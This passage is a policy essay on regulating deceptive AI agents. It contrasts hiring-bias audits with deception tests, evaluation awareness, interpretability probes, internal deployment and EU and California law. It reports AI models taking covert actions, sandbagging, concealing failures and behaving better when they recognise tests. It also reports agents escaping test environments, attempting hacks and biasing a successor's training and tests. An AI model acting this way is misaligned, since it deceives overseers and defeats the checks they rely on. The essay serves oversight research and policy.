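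- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the program rated high risk.

They are related by a simple formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting defendants. In a group of N, the program correctly rates p × (1 − FNR) × N as high risk. Multiplying that number by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number it wrongly rates as high risk. Dividing this second number by the (1 − p) × N defendants who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

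In the Broward County data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose a program had a PPV of 65% and an FNR of 35% for both groups. The formula then gives a false positive rate of 36% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. Different values of PPV and FNR would change these percentages, but if both groups shared them, the Black rate would still be about 1.6 times the white rate. Northpointe could have equalised the false positive rates only by making high-risk scores mean different things for the two groups or by missing a larger share of reoffenders in one of them.

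Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. Their three conditions are that a score means the same probability in each group, that people who turn out to reoffend have the same average score in each group, and that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in each group. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates. It can approximately meet them only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups reoffend at nearly equal rates. The proof applies to human judges as well as software.

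The conflict extends to hiring. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) translates Northpointe's standard into a requirement that the men and women an employer hires are equally likely to be skilled. Even a perfect predictor can meet that requirement and fail the four-fifths rule. If 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified, a tool that selects exactly those 80 people has an impact ratio of 0.60. To reach 0.80 without rejecting any qualified men, it would also have to select ten women labelled unqualified in the data.

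The data may be wrong. If managers used to give women worse ratings for the same work, a tool trained on those ratings would accurately predict the managers' opinions. Arrest records have a similar problem, since people can reoffend without being arrested. None of the formulas can detect these errors. One respondent to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's draft rule raised the opposite problem, objecting that the audit "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group" and so could find a tool biased when the groups really did differ.

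Bias can therefore be measured in several ways, and a law that required a tool to be fair by every measure would usually be impossible to obey. But a legislature can choose one measure and accept its faults. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and hard to justify for predicting reoffending, while Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend any measure. New York City chose the impact ratio. People who prefer another measure may still object, but two auditors with the same files and categories will get the same number.

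A legislature would have to make a similar choice about deception, such as whether to count omissions as well as false statements, but that choice alone would not produce a reliable number. The hiring audit normally uses the tool's past decisions about real applicants, and the city allows invented test data only when there are too few of those decisions. Tests for deception rely mainly on invented cases, and a model may behave differently in them than in real use.

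### Tests for deception

The *AI Deception* survey divides these tests into static ones, which give the model a fixed question or scenario, and interactive ones, in which the situation develops as the model acts. Liu and colleagues test for dishonesty under pressure and for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in an evaluation to hide what it can do. Testing for either requires a baseline. A wrong answer is evidence of dishonesty only if the model gives the right answer without pressure, and a low score is evidence of sandbagging only if the model does better when it has no reason to hold back.

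In a large study of this kind, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether training could reduce scheming, which they define as secretly pursuing misaligned goals (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Because they could not observe goals directly, they counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. In one test, the model comes across documents implying that the company will not release a model that does too well in chemistry, and then takes a chemistry exam.

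The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult and reason about a short written policy against covert action and deception before acting. They then tested the models in 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments that differed substantially from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

This is a large improvement, but 0.4% is still one case in 250, and the figure is hard to translate into a rate for ordinary use. The researchers designed the environments to tempt the model, and most real tasks offer less temptation, but real users may create temptations the researchers did not think of. The figure is also an average, so a different mix of the same evaluations would have given a different result.

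Developers now publish results like these in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. A few dozen scenarios per model are enough to make luck an implausible explanation for a large difference, such as one model breaking a rule in 40% of scenarios and its successor in 3%. But testers would need about 5,000 scenarios per model to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 4% to 3%.

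Developers who build a product on a model often add their own instructions, which can change how the model behaves. A regulator would therefore have to decide whether to test the model alone or the product with its instructions.

Results from different developers are also hard to compare, because each developer decides which actions to count as deceptive and how difficult to make its scenarios. A law could require every company to run the same test, as New York City does for hiring tools, but no test of deception is yet as widely accepted as the impact ratio.

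A test result may also go out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues found that replacing 1% to 5% of a model's further training data with flawed examples was enough to make it dishonest in unrelated subjects. A test of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the developer has changed little.

### The statistics of rare behaviour

Even if the model behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary use, the results would be hard to interpret. Serious deception may be rare, and a short series of tests can easily miss it.

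Suppose an agent conceals a failure in a proportion p of its tasks. It behaves well in one test with probability 1 − p, and in n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. An auditor who sees no concealment in n tests can calculate an upper limit for p. By convention, this is the value at which a clean run would have a 5% chance of occurring, so the auditor solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, the solution is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

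| Independent tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

If the agent concealed failures in more than 0.3% of tasks, an auditor who ran a thousand tests would have at least a 95% chance of seeing it do so. A thousand clean tests are therefore evidence that the rate is no higher than 0.3%, but they do not prove that it is zero. If users gave the agent a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 concealed failures daily. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million clean tests.

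If the agent misbehaves once in 1,000 tests, the upper limit rises to nearly 0.5%, and the auditor would need almost 1,600 tests with no other failures to bring it back to 0.3%. The company could fix that case and start again, but it would need to test the fix on cases that the engineers did not use to develop it.

The tests must also be independent and resemble the tasks the agent will meet. A thousand reworded versions of the same payment fault are closer to one test than to a thousand. If the agent conceals failures only when it has read that the company plans to replace it, an auditor who never includes that detail will find no concealment, however many tests they run. Automated testing makes it easy to repeat scenarios, but a person or a program still has to think of different ones.

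The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. That assumption is safe for the hiring tool, because the employer's files record who applied and whom the tool selected. But an agent's false report may look like a true one until somebody checks the work. If the auditor notices only half of the false reports, the measured rate will be half the real one.

Bias auditors rarely face these difficulties because they measure common events. The tool selects or rejects every applicant, so a few hundred decisions can reveal a large disparity. Rare events matter less to them, since an impact ratio of 0.70 reflects average outcomes. A single deceptive incident could be serious enough to matter, particularly if the agent had access to important systems. The acceptable rate of deception may therefore be far too low for ordinary testing to verify, and lawmakers have no agreed equivalent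 of the four-fifths rule for setting it.

### Evaluation awareness

A larger sample does not help if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is probably being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as an implausible company or a secret document placed conveniently where the agent will find it.

A model might misbehave in 1% of real cases but always behave well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 96% of tests, it can misbehave only in the remaining 4%, so the auditor will measure a failure rate of 0.04% (1% × 4%), one twenty-fifth of the real rate.

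With 1,000 tests, the auditor has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures. The usual calculation would then put the failure rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, although the rate in real use is more than three times that limit. Three million tests would produce about 1,200 failures and a very precise estimate of 0.04%, which would be correct for tests but too low for real use.

Schoen and colleagues found evidence of this effect in their own study. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be an alignment test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered this reasoning to treat the situation as a test, and more common when they altered it to treat the situation as real. They concluded that awareness of testing might account for part of the drop from 13% to 0.4%, but could not determine how much.

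A model's suspicion that it is being tested does not prove that it has changed its behaviour, since a careful model might note the possibility and act the same way regardless. A model might also suspect a test during much of its real work, and any good behaviour caused by that suspicion would then reach real users too. The 1% model above is dangerous because it can tell tests from real tasks, and a high rate of suspicion during tests does not show that a model can do this.

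A short formula shows what the auditor is missing. Let m be the rate of misbehaviour in real use, r the share of tests the model recognises, and k the fraction of its usual misbehaviour that remains when it recognises a test. Assume that it never mistakes real work for a test. Then:

measured rate = m × (1 − r + r × k)

If recognition makes no difference, k is 1 and the measured rate equals the real rate. If the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, k is 0 and the formula gives the 0.04% in the example. If k is one half, the measured rate for the same model would be 0.52%. An auditor who measures 0.04% and knows that r is 96% still cannot tell whether the real rate is 0.04%, 1% or something in between, because k is also unknown. Experiments such as those of Schoen and colleagues provide some information about k, but only for the models and scenarios they cover. They also depend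 on the model's reasoning being readable and reflecting what the model is actually doing.

Evaluation awareness also means that a better score may not reflect better behaviour. An employer can improve its impact ratio by selecting more women, which is largely what the law was meant to achieve, even if the employer acts only to avoid trouble. A developer that trains a model until it passes a deception test may have made the model more honest, or may have taught it to recognise the test. Both outcomes produce the same score, so a law that rewarded the score could encourage either.

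### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability research, which tries to identify what the numerical activity inside a model represents, offers a possible way round this problem. If an auditor could directly detect an intention to deceive, it would matter less whether the model had recognised the test. The *AI Deception* survey describes two main approaches. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that learns to distinguish the internal activity in honest and deceptive answers, or look for individual features of the activity that are associated with deception.

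To validate a probe, researchers need examples they already know are deceptive. They can instruct a model to lie, but such a lie may look different inside the model from one it tells for its own reasons. Researchers have few examples of the second kind, since those are what the probe is meant to find. The survey also warns that models may learn to manipulate or evade the tools that inspect them.

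Even an accurate probe would raise many false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose a model gives a million answers, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones would correctly flag 95 answers and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. An investigator could examine the flagged answers more closely, but a regulator could not treat each flag as a breach.

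A company can benefit from a monitor that catches only some deception. If a law used the same monitor as its test, regulators would have to treat a model as honest whenever the monitor found nothing, and nobody yet knows how often they would be wrong.

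## Deciding when the duty begins: training, internal use or release

For most products, legal duties begin at sale or first use, and laws that require employers to audit hiring tools follow the same pattern. But a model may deceive its developer months before anyone sells it.

### Sale, use and decisions about people

Under Title VII, a rejected applicant's claim arises from the employer's decision. New York City requires an audit before an employer uses a hiring tool, but not for a tool that its developer never releases. Duties under European product law begin when a product is supplied. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives the example of a CV-screening program, where the company that develops it has duties as a provider and a bank that uses it has duties as a deployer. The AI Act does not cover research and development before release.

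This timing suits harms that arise from deployment. Suppose a developer trains four versions of a hiring tool, discards three that rank women too low, and sells the fourth to a bank. The discarded versions rejected no applicants, so investigators would have found no victims. The sale also makes it clear who is responsible, and the bank's files soon contain the selection rates an auditor needs. If the tool turns out to be unfair, the bank can stop using it and reconsider the applicants.

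The duty may still take effect late. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools.

### Harm before release

An agent that hides failed repairs developed that tendency in training, and it will probably mislead the developer's own engineers first. Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities useful for cyberattacks, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its announcement. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, 2025).

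A model can also do damage without reaching the market. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that a developer might build a dangerous model, by accident or deliberately for safety research, and decide not to release it, but thieves could still copy it.

The larger worry is that companies use these models to build their successors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a "misalignment cycle" in which an agent with unintended aims helps to prepare the training data and tests for the next model. The agent could bias the data so that the next model shares its aims, and weaken the tests so that nobody notices. That model is more capable, and helps to build a third. If the legal duty began only at release, the developer might then defend the third model with tests that the second had helped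 to write.

Pistillo and colleagues present the cycle as a possibility, but they have firmer evidence that internal use can endanger outsiders. They report that in 2026 all the leading AI companies lost control of agents in potentially serious but containable incidents, all of which began in internal deployment. Some agents tried to hack government websites and other companies. A law that covered only released products could have missed all of these incidents.

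### AI research inside the laboratories

The same report gives figures for how much work companies now assign to their own models. Anthropic said in November 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

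"Led" here means that the agent completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. People were therefore still involved in the 26% of research that Claude led, and they still set the overall direction and decide what to release. The share of code is a weaker guide to the agents' influence, because much code is routine. The rise in work that Claude leads matters more for alignment, because people see fewer of the individual steps.

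They also read very little of what the agents do. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and staff examine about 50. That implies the platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read no more than one in a million. Most of the rest are presumably harmless, but if an agent could fool the monitors, a human reader would be unlikely to catch it.

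Outsiders know these figures because the companies chose to publish them. The reports developers issue with a new model describe that model at its public release and do not cover how the company runs its research.

### The EU AI Act before release

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models begin, in principle, when a company places a model on the EU market. Article 2 exempts systems and models that a developer builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It also exempts research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market or enters service. Apollo Research reads this second exemption as covering everything up to the first deployment of any kind, including pretraining.

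Other provisions apply earlier for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), such a model's lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run, and the developer must assess and reduce systemic risk from then on. The developer should also estimate the amount of computation before the run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly before the model exists.

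These duties are easiest to apply to a model that the company later sells in Europe. If the company plans to keep the model to itself, the legal texts conflict. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* excludes models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also rules out the internal-use exclusion for them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, however, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and a company could argue that its in-house research agent is one of these.

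Pistillo has a good reply based on Recital 97, which treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into an AI system and put that system into service. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the developer's own use in the Union. An agent is a system in this sense because it combines a model with tools and permissions. Giving an agent to engineers in a Paris office could therefore bring both the agent and its model under the Act. Under the opposite reading, the law would oddly cover a company's weaker in-house systems but not its most capable ones.

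The research exemption complicates this argument. A model that a company uses for research but also intends to sell does not qualify, because research is not its only purpose. An agent built only to do AI research is a harder case. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, in which scientific research is small in scale (under one tonne of a substance a year) and takes place in controlled conditions, while product-oriented research develops a product or scales up its production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model trained in a laboratory to study deception, but not an agent that improves the company's next commercial model. A company would prefer an analogy with EU data-protection law, which describes scientific research much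 more broadly and includes privately funded technological development.

Whether the Act applies also depends on where the agent or its output is used. If an American company uses an agent only in California, it has not supplied the agent for use in the Union. The Act might still apply if the company's European staff used the agent's output, but that would be a strained way to regulate an American laboratory. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

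### Internal use in California and Britain

SB 53 avoids most of this argument by expressly requiring large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their own frontier models. Maheshwari and colleagues interpret SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act and the EU's Code of Practice as requiring developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. The gap between the rules for release and those for internal use is therefore narrower than it was before 2025. But SB 53's duty covers only catastrophic risk, so routine deception by models used inside the company can fall outside it.

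Britain has no comparable law. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee listed "insufficient controls on internal pre-release deployment, training and containment" among ten gaps in the country's AI safety arrangements. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) notes that the UK's AI Security Institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to a model before release.

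The committee's description is broader than California's duty on internal use because it includes training and containment (the measures that keep a model inside its test environment). The committee reports that agents have already broken out of test environments. A company may test an agent before giving it any work, so a duty that began with internal use could fail to cover an escape during those tests.

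Some American groups also want the law to cover more of what companies do internally. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues for safeguards on risky uses "behind closed doors". *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

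### What a computing threshold misses

Legislators who want a duty to begin before release need some way to pick out the models that matter. Computing power is the usual choice because a company has to plan it in advance. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the model's weights) on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. This is 10% below the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of California's. Training the same design on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 operations and exceed the EU threshold, although the two models would probably behave much alike.

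Suppose the developer trains the smaller version, then gives it better tools and more time to work on each task. The training total stays at 9 × 10^24 operations, but the model may now be a far more capable agent. According to the Centre for Future Generations, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found that such additions can introduce dangerous capabilities, including deception. Further training by the developer does count towards the total, so another 2 × 10^24 operations would put the model over the EU threshold.

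Modifying another company's model rarely triggers the duty. The European Commission generally treats the modifier as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, or 3 × 10^24 operations in this example. Yet the Centre for Future Generations reports that removing a model's safety mechanisms could cost as little as $200.

The EU has a partial remedy. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It could designate the model in the example, but only after learning how capable the model was, which is unlikely while the developer keeps it in-house. The Commission calls computing power an "imperfect proxy", but computing power is the only one of the usual triggers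 that an official can apply before there is a model to examine.

### Capability, company size and internal use as triggers

A threshold based on measured capability would be closer to the danger, and would cover an efficient model that needed little computing power. Some companies already use one. In a reply published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI said that models that reach, or are expected to reach, its "Critical" capability level need extra safeguards during development, whether or not it releases them. But somebody has to measure the capability, and a model that deliberately underperforms could stay below the threshold. A capability threshold may also miss a model of modest ability that habitually deceives people.

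Company size is much easier to check. According to a California State Assembly summary of amendments, legislators limited the requirement for a full safety framework to large developers and gave frontier developers earning less than $500 million a lighter reporting duty. This protects small firms from costs they may not be able to afford. But the revenue threshold works badly for internal use, because a laboratory funded by investors could train a frontier model, sell nothing and face only the lighter duty.

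The start of internal use is a natural trigger for a duty covering alignment risks, since that is when an agent first gets access to the company's code and data. It applies regardless of the model's size or the company's income. But the date is easy to dispute, because engineers try out unfinished versions during training, and a company could describe months of useful work as testing. Used alone, this trigger would also cover every small firm that builds a chatbot for its own staff.

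Laws therefore combine triggers. For example, SB 53's duty on internal use applies only if the computing power used to train the model and the developer's revenue both exceed California's thresholds. Each condition spares some companies that pose little risk but also creates another gap in coverage. The 9 × 10^24 FLOP model, if kept in-house and equipped with good tools, would escape the California duty and, unless the Commission designated it, the EU's systemic-risk duties as well.

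### The case against early duties

The AI Act's research exemptions are meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science (Recital 25). Most experiments never become products, and a legal duty on each one would take time from researchers who are not endangering anybody. The Commission took some account of this when it set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for identifying general-purpose models. It disregarded several smaller models because academics and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research.

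A duty that begins during training could hinder alignment research. Researchers sometimes train a model to deceive so they can study how deception arises and test ways to detect it. If the first sign of deception in training triggered a legal duty, these researchers would be among the first to face it, while a company that never looked for deception might face no duty.

A duty that begins before release also puts confidential information at risk. Competitors can learn a good deal about a company's strategy from the size and timing of a planned training run, and a government file on unreleased models would attract spies. Companies could report in confidence, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest, but the public would then have to trust officials to read the reports properly.

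The hardest objection to starting the duty at training is that officials would be acting before any harm was visible. With a hiring tool, they can point to the selection rates. At the start of a training run, they have an estimate of computing power, and even the developer does not know exactly how the model will behave. Stopping the run would impose a large and certain cost to prevent a harm that might never happen, and a court could reasonably ask for better evidence.

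How much these objections matter depends on what the early duty requires. For the EU's notice, a company mainly has to estimate the computing used to two significant figures and explain how it reached the estimate. This costs little compared with a training run of this size, and officials at least learn that the model is coming. The case for early notice is therefore much stronger than the case for early prohibition. Officials could hold back heavier demands until a company gives the model access to important systems, when there is also some behaviour to examine.

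## Choosing between rules on design, results and process

A duty that begins early enough can still achieve little if it requires the wrong thing. A legislature worried about an agent that hides its failures could tell the developer how to build the agent, limit how often the agent may mislead people, require a plan for managing the risk, or require the developer to publish what it knows. The choice depends mostly on what officials understand about the technology and what they can measure.

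### Four forms of rule

A design rule specifies how to build or operate something. A performance rule sets a result and leaves the method to the company. A management rule requires the company to study its own risks, write a plan to control them and, usually, carry it out. A disclosure rule requires the company to give information to officials, customers or the public. The table gives invented examples of each.

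| Form of rule | Hiring tool | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Do not use an applicant's sex as an input | Do not let the agent edit the tests that check its work |
| Performance | Keep the impact ratio at 0.80 or above | Report false successes in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| Management | Assess the risk of bias every year and act on the findings | Assess the risk of losing control of the agent and follow a written plan to reduce it |
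| Disclosure | Publish the selection rates for men and women | Publish the results of deception tests |

The first three forms come from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which sorts rules by the stage of a company's work that they affect. Management rules apply when a company plans, design rules (which the paper calls "technology-based") when it acts, and performance rules to what it produces. The paper does not count disclosure as a fourth form. If a law aims to inform the public, the paper treats disclosure as the goal, and the government must still choose a way to secure it, such as a fixed format for labels. If the law aims to make managers more aware of a risk, the paper treats disclosure as an elementary kind of management rule. For AI, a separate category is useful because some duties require publication but no plan. For example, a frontier developer below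 SB 53's revenue threshold must publish basic facts about a new model but need not write a safety framework.

### When each form works

According to Coglianese and Lazer, a performance rule is practical when the government can measure the result, or something closely correlated with it, at a reasonable cost. A design rule is practical when companies work in similar ways and their technology is stable, because one prescription will suit most of them for years. The case for a management rule is strongest when officials can neither measure the result nor prescribe a method.

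Meat inspection is one example of regulating process. American inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which does not reveal bacteria, and new processing methods were taking up more of the inspectors' time. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at each stage, find the points where they could control them, set a limit for each point and record what they did when they exceeded it. Each plant chooses its own limits. Inspectors can review the plan and the records, and they can also test their own samples in a laboratory, which gives them some check on whether the plan works. For a deceptive AI agent, the nearest equivalent to those samples is a test of its behaviour, but the agent may recognise that it is being tested.

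The hiring tool meets the condition for a performance rule because anyone with the files can calculate an impact ratio, even though hiring programs differ a great deal. The agent meets the conditions for neither a performance rule nor a design rule. No test of its honesty is as well established as the impact ratio. Nobody knows which training methods a design rule should prescribe, and developers change their methods too quickly for such a rule to stay current.

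Coglianese and Crum (2025) reach a similar conclusion about AI in general in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that its uses and internal designs are too varied for fixed standards, and recommend management rules that require companies to keep people watching their systems. They make an exception for narrow applications such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, which can undergo the same test as any other brakes. This exception fits hiring tools fairly well but general-purpose agents badly.

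A ban on deceptive models would require technology that does not yet exist. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn that a regulatory goal may be unachievable for this reason. Their example is a requirement to put a hidden watermark in AI-generated text, when experts dispute whether this can be done reliably. Developers could respond to a ban on deceptive models by withdrawing their products, or more likely by interpreting the ban so narrowly that it had little effect.

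### Why a plan may stay on paper

A management rule has its own weakness, which Coglianese and Lazer set out in a simple model. A company first decides whether to make a plan, which costs Cp. It then learns M, its own gain or loss from carrying the plan out. P1 is the penalty it expects for having no plan, and P2 is the penalty it expects for having a plan and not following it. Once the plan exists, the company will carry it out if:

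M > −P2

If M is positive, the company gains by acting, so the government only needs to make it study the problem. For example, a Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires companies to plan how to use less of them, but not to follow the plan, on the theory that many will find that using less saves them money.

Suppose a developer spends $2 million studying whether its agent conceals failures, and finds that the remedy would delay a release and cost it $50 million. M is then −$50 million. If the law punished only the lack of a plan, the developer would study the problem thoroughly but not fix it. To change that decision, the expected penalty for inaction must exceed $50 million. If officials would detect inaction one time in five, the fine would have to exceed $250 million.

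Food companies have some reason to act anyway, since customers leave a brand that makes them ill. Customers cannot react to deception they have not noticed, and much of the harm from losing control of an agent could fall on people who never bought it. M is therefore more likely to be negative for alignment work than for food hygiene, at least when the remedy is expensive. Some alignment work pays for itself, because nobody wants to buy an agent that lies about whether it has finished a job.

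### Safety frameworks in California

SB 53 is mainly a management and disclosure law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its frontier models. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's oversight.

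The statute does not set those thresholds or prescribe the safeguards. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

The law requires companies to carry out their plans, which avoids the simplest failure in Coglianese and Lazer's model. But developers write their own plans, and a more careful promise can carry more legal risk. Suppose one company promises to stop using any agent that conceals failures in more than one test task in 1,000, and another promises that senior staff will consider the test results. If both agents conceal failures in one task in 500, the first company breaks its framework if it keeps using its agent, while the second can keep using its agent once senior staff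 have considered the results.

A company can also change what it promised, but it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Publication puts some pressure on companies because employees, journalists and rival firms can compare frameworks. That pressure is weaker where a developer has removed details to protect trade secrets or security, which the law allows if the developer describes what it removed and why.

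### The EU's systemic-risk duties

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) expands these short duties into a long rule about how providers manage risk. For each of the main systemic risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. The signatory then adds a safety margin, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it is.

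This is stricter than SB 53. The framework has to be "state-of-the-art", so a signatory cannot comply just by keeping a weak promise, and the Code prescribes what must follow an unacceptable result. But the signatory still sets the tiers and decides what is acceptable. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, but measuring its propensities (what it tends to do) is optional. A company could therefore base its tiers for loss of control on how well a model can write software or work unsupervised, and leave out how often it deceives people.

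The Code requires safeguards to be appropriate, and robust enough to withstand deliberate attack, but lets the company choose them. It lists filtering training data, monitoring outputs and limiting early access to trusted users only as examples. The drafters also accept that a company may find a better method, and say that such methods deserve wider use. Companies that do not sign the Code may use other appropriate means to show that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

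Other legislatures have made much the same choice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six American state bills, the EU Code, the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine call for a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risk and some form of publication. They overlap enough for one document to serve several laws. METR (2025), a group that evaluates frontier models, drafted a sample framework with passages derived from both the Code and SB 53.

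This agreement is weak evidence that frameworks make models safer. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already writing and publishing them, so legislators were partly copying the industry. A better defence of frameworks is that they produce information. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* argues that premature rules could entrench ineffective policies, that delay could leave the public exposed, and that SB 53 can supply evidence for later laws. This is a reasonable case for starting with management and disclosure rules, provided that officials check the companies' claims and legislators return to the subject.

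### Data requirements and technical standards for high-risk systems

The AI Act is more specific about hiring tools and other high-risk systems. Article 10 requires their training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. Developers must also examine the data for likely biases and take steps to correct them. Coglianese and Crum cite the provision on statistical properties as an example of a prescriptive rule.

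If a hiring tool learned from the records of 900 men and 100 women, and women make up 40% of current applicants, an inspector can find the mismatch by counting. The developer can then collect more records or give the existing ones different weights, without having to explain how the finished model reasons.

Design rules on bias can fail too. Coglianese and Crum point out that a ban on using race as an input does not prevent discrimination if a model can learn the same pattern from postcodes. The ban might even stop a developer from checking for the problem. Requiring representative data has a similar limit, because a balanced set of records can still contain managers' unfair ratings. In hiring, however, an auditor can compare selection rates across groups afterwards to find out whether the design rule has worked.

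"Sufficiently representative" and "appropriate" also need interpretation, and for much of it the EU relies on technical standards drafted by two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Once the EU has published a reference to a finished standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. An engineer can then work from a list of procedures and measurements instead of guessing what a court would consider appropriate. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, but the drafters missed their 2025 deadline, and the shortage of standards was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk obligations.

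A standards committee writing rules on bias can choose among the existing fairness formulas or require a company to report more than one. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) notes that turning either "fairness" or "dangerous capabilities" into a working rule requires value judgements and is sometimes not technically feasible. Writing such a rule for deceptive tendencies is harder still. A committee could standardise how companies document their deception tests, but it could not yet specify a score that shows a model to be honest. It also has no equivalent of counting the men and women in a training set, because researchers do not know which properties of the data would make a model honest.

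Some researchers have nevertheless proposed methods that a design rule for alignment could require. Four are specific enough to examine as if they were already law.

### Keeping a model's reasoning legible

A law could require developers to keep a model's written reasoning readable, and could forbid designs that move the reasoning into internal numbers that people cannot follow. It could also forbid developers from rewarding or punishing a model for the content of its written reasoning.

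The reason for the last prohibition is that punishing bad intentions can teach an agent to hide them. Suppose a developer lowers the agent's reward whenever its reasoning mentions faking a test. The agent can avoid the penalty by no longer faking tests or by no longer mentioning it, and training does not distinguish the two. The Code asks companies to describe the limits of their safeguards, and its example is a related problem in which training on bad behaviour makes later instances harder to identify.

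An inspector could read the program that calculates rewards to see whether it scores the reasoning. Checking whether the reasoning is useful takes an experiment. Suppose a monitor examines 100 runs in which an agent is known to have cheated. It catches 40 from the agent's actions alone and 80 when it can also read the reasoning. If the figures for the next model are 40 and 45, the reasoning has lost most of its value as evidence, even if it is still in fluent English. Requiring this check amounts to a performance rule, with the usual difficulty that somebody must first find or create the 100 cases.

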